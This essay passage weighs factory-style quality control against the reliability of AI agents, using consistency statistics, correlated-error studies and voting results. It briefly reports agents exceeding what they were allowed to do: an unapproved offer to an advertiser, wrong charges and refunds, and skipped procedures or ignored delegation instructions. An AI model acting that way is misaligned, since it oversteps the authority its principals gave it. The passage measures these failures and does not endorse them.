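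In *Learning Through Application*, Basili looks back on 25 years of a NASA laboratory that he helped run from 1976, which studied the ground software for satellites. The laboratory first tried models from the research literature, but they often didn't fit. It then built its own baselines for cost, defects and code reuse, and used them to set goals and show improvement. It eventually covered more than 100 projects. So a baseline for knowledge work is possible, at least when the projects are of one kind and somebody has the job of learning from them. Basili insists on the second condition because teams under pressure to deliver don't produce such lessons as a by-product. The small company has far more runs to learn from than NASA had satellites, but the runs are much more varied, and nobody has the job of studying them.

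### What these critics keep from the factory

None of these writers rejects the factory model entirely. Thomke and Reinertsen call small batches a critical principle of lean manufacturing, the approach that grew out of Toyota's factories, and think they are even more useful in development. They describe a maker of computer peripherals that began testing its software in much smaller batches. Testing time fell from 48 months to 2.5, and defects fell by a third, though they admit these results were exceptional.

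In an interview with the Swedish consultancy Softhouse, Reinertsen treats batch size as a trade-off. Small batches reveal problems sooner, but each batch carries a fixed overhead, such as running the tests. Automated testing has reduced that overhead, making it practical for programmers to test small changes. By the same reasoning, a company that already has automated tests could ask its agent for ten small changes instead of one enormous one.

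Agent work does require abandoning some factory habits. Reinertsen (2011), in *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development*, imagines an emergency room that strictly copies Toyota, treating patients in order of arrival and admitting nobody once it reaches its limit. Reviewers of agent work face a milder version of this problem. A payment awaiting approval should not wait behind ten meeting summaries just because they arrived first.

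### Borrowing from safety engineering and insurance

Deming himself accepted that his method did not fit circumstances "in which mistakes and duds are inevitable but intolerable" (quoted by Raczynski). An agent that deletes the customer database is an obvious candidate. Critics who start from such cases include Princeton researchers who study agent reliability, and Trout and others, who have written about insurance.

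A quality manager asks how often an agent gets something wrong, while a safety engineer picks an accident that must not happen and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. Suppose the accident is the small company's agent paying $40,000 to a fraudster. A forged invoice has to arrive, the agent has to accept it as real, and every later check has to let the payment through. The engineer then looks for anything that could defeat several checks at once. If a second agent compares the payment with the same forged invoice, the account numbers will match, and a third agent doing the same would add nothing. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had would help a lot, as would requiring a person's approval before the agent can pay out more than $500.

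The company can adopt that rule before it has any record of the agent's work. It doesn't need to know the defect rate, or even to have thought of forged invoices, because the limit caps the loss from any single payment, whatever the cause.

An insurer needs to know how much it might have to pay out in a bad year, and it can't work that out from the defect rate alone. Suppose 1,000 companies buy insurance against an agent error that costs $10,000, and each has a 1 percent chance of suffering one in any year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $100,000. If the errors are independent, a reserve of $200,000 will fall short less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and the errors come from a single fault that strikes everyone in the same year. Each company's risk is still 1 percent and the average cost is still $100,000 a year, but the insurer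 pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 million in the other, which bankrupts it.

The two groups of critics have different attitudes to risk, but both favor limiting the damage when something goes wrong. QWAN's *Turning unpredictability into profit* (2016), a listener's notes on a talk by Reinertsen, records his advice to control exposure by managing consequences instead of how often things go wrong, for example by releasing a new feature to a thousand users before a billion. Reinertsen wants people to take more risks, and a safety engineer's limits on damage make many of those risks acceptable.

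Safety analysis has its own weaknesses. It depends on someone imagining the accident, or at least putting a limit in the right place. It is also slow, and working backwards from everything that might go wrong in one contract summary would take longer than reading the contract. It does little to prevent small everyday errors, which may cost a company more in total than the disasters the analysis prevents. A company that records no defect rate will also find it hard to tell whether its agent is improving.

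### The reply from the factory side

Defenders of factory methods can accept that design is different but point out that much knowledge work isn't design. Even Thomke and Reinertsen accept that some development tasks, such as running clinical trials, are fairly repetitive. In *Point/Counterpoint* (2008), a debate in *IEEE Software*, Ed Weller and David Card recommended control charts for key parts of software development, under the right conditions. Raczynski and Bill Curtis answered that software tasks involve too wide a mix of skill levels, complexity and project conditions for the charts to have much power.

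Weller (2000), in *Practical applications of statistical process control*, reported using the method on data from code inspections and tests to assess a major software release during testing and to predict its quality after shipment. He judged that the benefits could exceed the costs. Inspection and testing recur even when the code is new each time. Agent work has recurring parts too. The small company's agent opens documents, runs tests and matches bank entries every week, and the owner could chart any of these even though the agent's jobs differ.

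The second half of the reply is that Toyota's methods also govern how people solve problems. In *Lean Knowledge Work*, Staats and Upton (2011) drew on studies of about 1,800 projects at Wipro, an Indian IT services company. Their six principles include making tacit knowledge explicit and using the scientific method to solve problems quickly. Staats and Upton found that the lean projects took 5 percent less time than forecast on average, while the others typically finished on schedule. The lean projects also came in 9 percent under budget, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

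The Wipro results are decent evidence that factory ideas can help with knowledge work, though the teams that adopted them may have differed in other ways. They are weaker evidence about quality, because the lean projects had no fewer defects than the others. Staats and Upton tentatively attribute this to standards that were already high. The gains were in time and money, so they give a company little reason to expect that these methods will make its agents more reliable.

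The two sides disagree on five questions of fact. Supporters of the manufacturing analogy would answer yes to each, at least for routine work, and the critics would mostly answer no.

1. Do an agent's varied tasks have enough causes in common for measurements of past tasks to predict the next one?
2. Are the errors of agents that share a model independent enough for repeated attempts and extra checks to catch them?
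3. Do the errors a company has already seen indicate how much the worst one will cost?
4. Can users specify what would count as a defect before they see the result?
5. Does a good record remain informative after the developer changes the model that earned it?

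## Can varied tasks and random outputs be measured as one process?

Suppose the small company's agent succeeds on 80 percent of its runs. Two very different agents could produce that figure. An erratic agent has a four-in-five chance on every task it attempts. A consistent agent always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the other one. If the owner runs each task five times, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed is

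erratic agent: 0.8^5 ≈ 33 percent
consistent agent: 80 percent

The erratic agent's results vary between runs of the same task, while the consistent agent's vary only between tasks. Real agents show both kinds of variation, and statisticians can separate them. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

variation between tasks = variance of p
variation between runs = average of p × (1 − p)

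For any agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task add up to 0.16. The intraclass correlation is the share of this total that lies between tasks. It is 0 for the erratic agent and 1 for the consistent one. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report it alongside accuracy, because the accuracy from a single run isn't enough to tell real improvement from luck.

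Retrying helps the erratic agent if a person or an automatic test can recognise a good result. Two attempts raise its success rate to 96 percent, and three raise it to 99.2 percent. Retrying the consistent agent's failures only wastes money. Its owner should instead find out what the failing tasks have in common, then fix the cause or give those tasks to a person.

Retrying also has to be safe. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of requests to other software, warns that an agent whose actions have side effects "does not get free retries". Redoing a contract summary only replaces the first draft, but retrying a payment may pay the supplier twice.

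### Where the variation lies

Most of the variation seems to lie between tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 percent of the problems. The median intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between problems, was 0.74. These models wrote a single answer without using tools, but studies of agents found similar correlations. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports at least 0.71 in all four of its coding-agent settings, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for an agent running Claude Sonnet.

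This affects how much an owner can learn from a sample. When an agent does the same job repeatedly, each extra run adds less information than a new job would. As an approximation,

effective sample = outputs / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

where R is the number of runs of each task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Suppose the 60 clean outputs from the earlier example had come from twelve recurring jobs, each done five times. With ρ at 0.74, they would be worth about as much as 15 outputs from different jobs. The owner could then conclude only that the defect rate across jobs of this sort is below roughly 18 percent, instead of 5.

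Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error on the median model's score by only 14 percent. Someone with an hour for checking should therefore look at as many different tasks as possible. A few repeats are still necessary to tell an erratic agent from a consistent one, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

A high correlation doesn't make an agent dependable, either. The Sonnet agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. An average can hide this inconsistency. *MultiVerse* (2026) covers 23,760 combinations of model, surrounding software and task, with three runs of each. The overall success rate moved by less than one percentage point from run to run, yet 32.6 percent of the combinations changed outcome at least once. Shewhart would have called that process controlled because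 its average is predictable within narrow limits, but that gives little assurance to a customer who cares about one particular task.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most thorough attempt to measure these things separately is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest was GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

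The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA requires an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps, and they used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the calculations and server load.

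Their measure of whether an agent repeats its results is

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The consistent agent in the opening example would score 1, and the erratic one about 0.49. (The preprint's formula contained a mistake that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are out of date.)

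The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7 percent of tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency, at 0.80. An agent that always fails at the same things is easier to manage than its accuracy suggests, though that alone is not a reason to recommend it. According to Rabanser and colleagues, failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted debugging, while failures that change from run to run do not.

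The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the computing they used varied considerably across identical requests.

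The study also found that rewording an instruction can change an agent's accuracy, a source of variation that factories rarely have to consider. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. The rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the whole web may take a very different course. These same agents recovered well from simulated tool failures. At the small company, then, two employees who ask for the same thing in different words may in effect be submitting two different tasks.

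The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether agents broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could cause. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The researchers left these results out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and catastrophically the other 1 percent.

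The study tested agents on only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran them in only one way on each. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues exempt brainstorming, much as Reinertsen defended variability in product development.

Their most direct challenge to the factory view, made in an appendix, is that an agent has "no fixed demand distribution" from which to work out a failure rate. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what demands the system will face, but an agent may meet any website, tool or instruction. The objection holds for agents in general, but a particular company can record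 what it asks its own agent to do, and the useful question is what happens when those requests change.

### Newer agents

In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 agents. Other researchers have tested newer agents, though not with the full set of Princeton measures. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests everyday office work, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests auditing, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests business workflows. All figures in the table are percentages of tasks.

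| Test | Agent | One run | Every run | At least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoworkerBench*, 3 runs | Astra 6.2 max | 68 | 50 | 84 |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 | 87 |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 13 | 76 |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 18 | 44 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 48 | 79 |
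| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 25 | 89 |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69 percent chance of success on every audit task, all eight runs would succeed only 5 percent of the time. The actual figure is 44 percent, so a large part of its record consists of tasks it can do reliably. The audit results also show that averages can mislead. GPT-6 Astra easily beats Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single run, but Flash has more tasks on which it never fails. In the business workflows, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 4.6 have about the same average, 58 percent, but GPT-6 Astra's estimated rate of succeeding all 20 times is 47 percent, nearly twice Sonnet 4.6's.

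The choice of agent can therefore depend on whether the company can check results. On the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra did so in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus suits a company that can test several attempts, while Astra suits one that needs a single attempt to be right.

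On some work, the variation between runs has almost disappeared. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a computer on 50 tasks, five times each, and got the same score in all five runs on 48 of them. In APIFlow-Bench, the strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed in all five runs than when their runs were averaged.

Those tasks have definite right answers, whereas much of the difficulty in CoworkerBench is knowing what the agent may decide, promise or share. On 32 tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and in half of these tasks it did something the task prohibited in at least one failing run. In one such run, it made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar contrast between structured and open-ended tasks, so it probably isn't peculiar to one benchmark. The company's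 reconciliations may therefore already be steady enough to measure like factory work, while its dealings with suppliers are not.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Consider what a control chart does with varied tasks. The agent handles 200 tasks a week, half of them easy and half hard. It fails on 2 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, so its average failure rate is 11 percent. Shewhart's formula gives an upper limit of

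0.11 + 3 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.176

or 17.6 percent. One week the company moves its website to a new provider, and hard tasks rise to 90 percent of the work. The expected failure rate is then

0.9 × 20 percent + 0.1 × 2 percent = 18.2 percent

which is above the limit. The chart will signal in slightly more than half of such weeks, and the owner will look for something wrong with the agent, although the agent has not changed at all.

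The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the agent gets much worse at hard tasks and now fails on 50 percent of them, in a week when they make up only 20 percent of the work. The overall rate is

0.2 × 50 percent + 0.8 × 2 percent = 11.6 percent

and the chart looks perfectly normal.

The signal in the week of the move was arguably correct, since the mix of work had changed and Shewhart would have counted that as an assignable cause. But the owner wanted to know about the agent, and can detect a change in the mix more easily by counting the requests.

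### Grouping and adjusting

Factories that make small batches of many different parts have the same problem, and engineers have two standard remedies. They can group similar parts, as with Raczynski's separate charts for iron and brass, or put all the parts on one chart and plot how far each result is from what they expected for that part.

Grouping tasks by difficulty works well in the example. In the week of the website move, a chart for hard tasks alone would have 180 results and an upper limit of about 29 percent, so a failure rate of 20 percent would not trigger an alarm. In the week when the agent got worse, the chart would have 40 results and a limit of about 39 percent, so a failure rate of 50 percent would trigger one.

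To adjust for difficulty, the owner gives each task an expected chance of failure, f, before the agent starts. At the end of the week, the owner calculates

score = (actual failures − expected failures) / √(sum of f × (1 − f))

and investigates if the score is above 3 or below −3. In the week of the move, the owner would expect 36.4 failures. If 36 occurred, the score would be close to zero. In the bad week, the owner would expect 11.2 failures and see about 23, for a score of 3.8. This method avoids both mistakes and still uses all 200 results on a single chart.

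The method then depends on f. A factory knows which part it is about to make, but the owner has to judge how hard a task is before seeing the result, because anyone who grades difficulty afterwards can excuse every failure by calling the task hard. The type of task is an obvious guide, and another agent's record may also help. *Continue or Restart?* compares two coding agents that ran the same underlying models on 7,102 shared tasks. One solved 47 percent and the other 33 percent, but the tasks that were harder for one were generally harder for the other (rank correlation 0.67), so difficulty is at least partly a property of the task.

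Asking the agent to rate its confidence looks less promising. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they got right, and some of the most recent were worse. The agents also gave these estimates after finishing the work, when they had more information than they would at the start.

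Both remedies eventually leave too little data. Dividing the 200 weekly tasks into 20 types gives each type ten results a week. For a type with an 11 percent failure rate, the chart's upper limit is about 41 percent, so five of the ten tasks must fail before it signals. If that type's failure rate doubled to 22 percent, its chart would signal in about one week out of 21. The chart for all 200 tasks wouldn't help, because the overall rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. If every type's failure rate doubled at once, the overall chart would signal in the first week about nine times out of ten.

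Estimating f also takes a lot of runs. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, use the standard formula

runs needed = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / E²

where E is the acceptable margin of error at 95 percent confidence. To pin down a failure rate of about 20 percent to within five percentage points, the company would need 246 runs. At ten a week, that is almost six months, by which time the work may have changed. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least once something that happens in one run out of a hundred, it would need 299.

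Fournier and colleagues ran one arithmetic problem, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, through a small team of agents 290 times, and the paths still varied. In most of the runs, the manager agent did calculations itself, although its instructions told it to delegate the work and not to use the tools. Fournier and colleagues propose adding one line to the settings that gives the manager an empty list of tools. The exercise supports Deming's view that causes can recur even when the runs look different, but it took many repetitions of one task to see the pattern clearly.

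Neither remedy has any history to use for a task that the company has never given an agent. The owner can use the failure rate from tasks that seem similar, but the similarity is a guess, and the owner can't use a chart to correct it until more tasks of the same kind arrive.

### What lean methods changed at Wipro

Wipro's projects offer evidence from human teams on whether factory methods suit varied work. *Lean Principles, Learning, and Knowledge Work* (Staats, Brunner and Upton, 2011), the fuller study behind the short account in *Lean Knowledge Work*, compared 92 lean software projects with 1,111 others that Wipro completed between January 2005 and June 2007. For a project to count as lean, its team needed only to have a short training session, usually four hours, make a good-faith effort and use at least one lean technique.

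A comparison of such different projects would mean little if it used raw completion times. The researchers compared each project with its own plan:

schedule deviation = days late / planned length

They did the same for hours of work. This resembles the difficulty adjustment above, because Wipro and the customer had agreed on estimates before the work began. When customers changed what they wanted partway through, the study used the revised estimates.

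Lean projects did better on both hours and schedule. To allow for differences between projects, Staats and colleagues also matched each lean project with a similar non-lean one from the same business unit. The advantage in hours held in every comparison, but the advantage in schedule was not statistically significant when the matching included the amount of code (p = 0.57). Lean projects also varied less in how far they overran their planned time and hours, and this held in every comparison.

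The researchers measured quality as the number of defects customers found in acceptance testing per thousand lines of code. They had this figure for only 50 lean projects and 474 others. The lean projects had a lower average, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few lean projects, the study could have missed a real improvement, so it doesn't show that lean methods leave quality unchanged.

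Managers chose which projects would use lean methods, so something other than the methods could explain the results. Staats and colleagues checked whether better managers had run the lean projects and found that managers of lean and other projects had almost identical performance ratings. Some managers turned to lean methods because their projects were already in trouble, which would make the methods look worse than they are.

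What the teams did is more useful for agent work than the averages. Of the four lean principles the researchers looked for, the teams made the least progress on specifying each task in advance, because individual tasks seldom repeated. Their successes came mostly from finding problems earlier and simplifying the flow of work. One team that fixed defects noticed that ten developers were waiting for one tester. It had the developers test one another's work and dropped some redundant reviews, and output rose from 1.3 to 2.0 fixes per engineer per week.

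Standard procedures helped where tasks repeated. A team that built electronic forms for an insurer in many countries wrote one procedure for all of them, and had fewer defects and less rework. The small company could write a standard procedure for its reconciliations and, for its other work, concentrate on catching problems early.

### One prescribed step at a time

A company can also reduce variation by leaving the agent fewer choices. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, October 2026) tested this on 13 kinds of business procedure, including classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. In one condition, the agent received the whole written procedure at the start. In the other, a server released each new step only after the agent reported that it had finished the previous one. The test ran 15,475 trials across four models with downloadable weights.

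Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools. Across the four models, the share of such runs rose from 76–95 percent to 95–99 percent. On linear procedures, the runs could become almost identical. For example, one model had taken six different routes through the dangerous-goods procedure and now took one.

The method also nearly eliminated a failure that ordinary accuracy scores miss, in which the agent gives the right answer without following the procedure. When the models were given the whole procedure at once, they did this in 2.1 to 4.5 percent of trials. In one customer-verification procedure, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that had skipped it. Giving the models one step at a time cut the overall rate to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

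This lowered the accuracy of the three stronger models by between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points. The small model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 2.3 points, which could be chance. Its share of answers that were both correct and backed by the procedure rose by 6.5 points, which is less likely to be chance. The losses were largest where the right next step depended on earlier results, since an agent that can't see ahead can't plan for the branches. In one procedure for classifying videos, the share of correct, procedure-backed answers fell by an average of 21.6 points. Each procedurally sound answer also cost two to three times as much.

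Some of the improvement in adherence comes from the design itself, because an agent that receives only one step at a time can hardly skip one. The result also depends on the lenient definition of adherence. When Schabert and Peters required the agent to use every expected tool, two of the stronger models followed the procedure less often than before. They acknowledge that they changed several things at once and did not test giving the agent one step at a time while letting it look ahead on request.

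The bigger gap for measurement is that each model attempted each task only once in each condition. The test shows that different tasks went through the procedure more uniformly, but it can't show whether repeating the same task would produce the same result.

Even so, the method helps a quality manager locate failures, because each step leaves a record. In a pilot, accuracy on the customer-service procedure fell 14 points under the new method. The records showed that two steps led the agent to check whether a case needed escalating before checking whether it had been resolved. Another agent reordered them in under a minute, and the loss shrank to 4 points. In Shewhart's terms, the step order was an assignable cause, and finding it didn't require a stable defect rate.

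That suggests prescribing steps for the bookkeeper's reconciliations, particularly when the model is small and cheap or an auditor will want the record. There is no procedure to prescribe for a bug whose cause is still unknown.

### What would settle the question

Benchmarks alone can't settle whether varied tasks can be measured as one process, because researchers choose the tasks and hold the mix fixed. A company could settle the question for its own work by recording, before each run, the type of task and a chance of failure predicted from earlier months. People who did not know the prediction would then check a random sample of the results. If tasks with a predicted failure rate of 20 percent did fail about 20 percent of the time, in both busy and quiet weeks and as the mix of tasks changed, the company could treat its varied work as one measurable process. If the predictions were no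 better than applying the overall average to every task, the critics would be right about that company.

The company should also rerun a few dozen tasks two or three times on test copies of its systems, to learn whether its agent is erratic or consistent. It could improve on the Wipro study by randomly choosing which tasks get new instructions or a prescribed procedure. Random assignment would have been hard to arrange with teams of engineers and long contracts, but it is easy with agents.

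Prediction will probably work for some tasks and not others. Tasks that are hard for one coding agent are hard for others often enough that predictions for bug fixes should be useful, and recurring reconciliations should be even easier to predict. Requests that arrive once a quarter will not produce enough results to test any prediction, even if the company records them carefully.

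## Are an agent's errors independent of one another?

If the small company's agent left the renewal date out of one contract summary, most owners would rightly reread the others. But if the agent's errors were independent, the omission would be no evidence about the other summaries.

An agent's errors can be linked in three ways. A model that misreads renewal clauses may repeat the mistake in every contract it reads, which makes a sample less informative. One mistake may also cause others within a run, as when an agent misreads the currency on page one and gets every later total wrong, which makes early checks more valuable. And a model that checks a summary may misread a clause in the same way as the model that wrote it, which makes the second review less useful than it seems.

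### How linked errors shrink a sample

The owner who found no defects in 60 outputs could put the defect rate below about 5 percent only because each output counted separately. Suppose the owner had instead picked six suppliers and checked ten summaries for each. Each supplier's contracts use the same template, so their summaries tend to be right or wrong together. The owner therefore applies the same discount as for repeated runs of one task, dividing the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of summaries per supplier and ρ is the correlation between summaries for the same supplier.

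The divisor comes from the variance of an average. When results are independent, their variances simply add up. When they are correlated, each result also varies together with the m − 1 others in its group, which multiplies the total variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The owner needs that many times as many outputs for the same precision. If ρ is 0.5, then

1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5
60 / 5.5 ≈ 11
1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

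so the sample is worth about 11 independent outputs, and finding no defects only puts the rate below about 24 percent.

The 24 percent limit is approximate, because one correlation doesn't fully describe how defects cluster. Suppose there is an even chance that a group's ten outputs are either all defective or all sound, and that otherwise defects occur independently. The correlation is again 0.5, but the exact limit is about 11 percent. The least favourable pattern gives about 26 percent, which is close to 24, so 24 percent is a sensible figure for a cautious owner.

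Checking more summaries from the same suppliers hardly helps. Even a thousand from each of the six would be worth no more than 6 / 0.5 = 12 independent ones. Two summaries from each of 30 suppliers also make 60, but those are worth 40 independent ones, which lowers the limit to about 7 percent.

Even a random sample of the whole month avoids the problem only for that month. Next month, a new template could cause the agent to make errors on every contract that uses it. The sample's usefulness for judging next month's work therefore depends on how many different sources of error it covered.

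### The same mistake in many programs

The value 0.5 is only an illustration. Software engineers have studied linked failures since at least 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program. The experiment tested the idea of running several versions and taking the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

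In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They tested the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They actually did so on 429. Among just the Pascal programs, fewer than three shared failures would have been expected under independence, but there were 419.

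Most of the errors came from two of the fifteen conditions in the specification, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But more than half of the 387 came from one program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two better programs can outvote. Without that program, the average before voting was about 173, so voting helped the others much less. When two of the three programs contain the circle mistake, their shared wrong answer wins the vote.

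Results on a wider range of problems are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Nogueira and colleagues also read the code and found that programs failing different tests often had the same underlying fault. A company that counts each pattern of failure as a separate problem will therefore overestimate how many problems it has.

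Both experiments compare many attempts at the same task, so they are most relevant to voting and retrying. They provide less evidence about whether an agent that mishandles one supplier's contract will mishandle another's, though the circle mistake appeared in two separate parts of the specification.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

One obvious remedy is to use models from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and examined the cases in which both models in a pair were wrong.

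| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and the models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

The table shows how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are mistaken, not how often both are mistaken. If three models vote and all are wrong, three different answers show the user that there is a problem, but two matching answers win the vote.

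More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies agreement of about 60 percent for two models of average accuracy, and about 74 percent for two models each one standard deviation above average. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points. A company that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

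The study doesn't establish why stronger models agree more. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models develop similar internal representations. They also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and better models may be more likely to choose them. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are probably on questions with one tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Unlike agreement on a tempting wrong answer, this would make shared errors look more common than they are.

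Different AI models can make strongly correlated errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged across the pairs, was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation among human forecasters.

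This way of scoring inflates the correlation. Suppose two forecasters give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens. Both have an error of −0.9, even if 10 percent was the best possible forecast. Anyone scored against that outcome shares its surprise. To see how much this matters, imagine two forecasters who know nothing and pick numbers between 0 and 1 at random, on questions where half the answers are yes:

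variance of the outcomes = 0.25
variance of the random forecasts = 1/12 ≈ 0.083
correlation of the errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Two forecasters with nothing in common would score almost the same as the three models, so the 0.77 alone doesn't show that the models share any failing.

Spiro takes the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues instead of calculating it from people's forecasts on these 568 questions. If the human figure were calculated the same way as the models', it would be inflated too, and the comparison could still be fair. Without the same questions and method for both, the claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's has no firm basis. Researchers could get a fairer measure by subtracting the Metaculus crowd's forecast, rather than the outcome, from each model's forecast and comparing what remains.

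The same study has better evidence of a shared failing. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this overestimate because it measures variation around each model's own average error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, deals with this problem more carefully. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that a hundred people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for a sample works for judges as well, with the panel as a single group:

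9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different families (0.39) as between models from the same family (0.44).

Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority opinion. Yet even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people had chosen the same label, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are equivalent to four to six independent votes, but simulated those panels by drawing labels from a common pool and defined the right answer as the majority view of the same people. This comparison, like the forecasting one, is therefore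 not like for like. The correlation among the models is far above the 0.08 that Patel and colleagues used for their Six Sigma agent, though the tasks were different.

### When one mistake leads to another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent it never noticed that anything had gone wrong.

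How often agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on the kind of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but solved the task 72 percent of the time, because a failing test often exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. The small company's agent can run tests on its bug fixes, so it will probably recover from many of its mistakes there, but it gets no such feedback on a contract summary.

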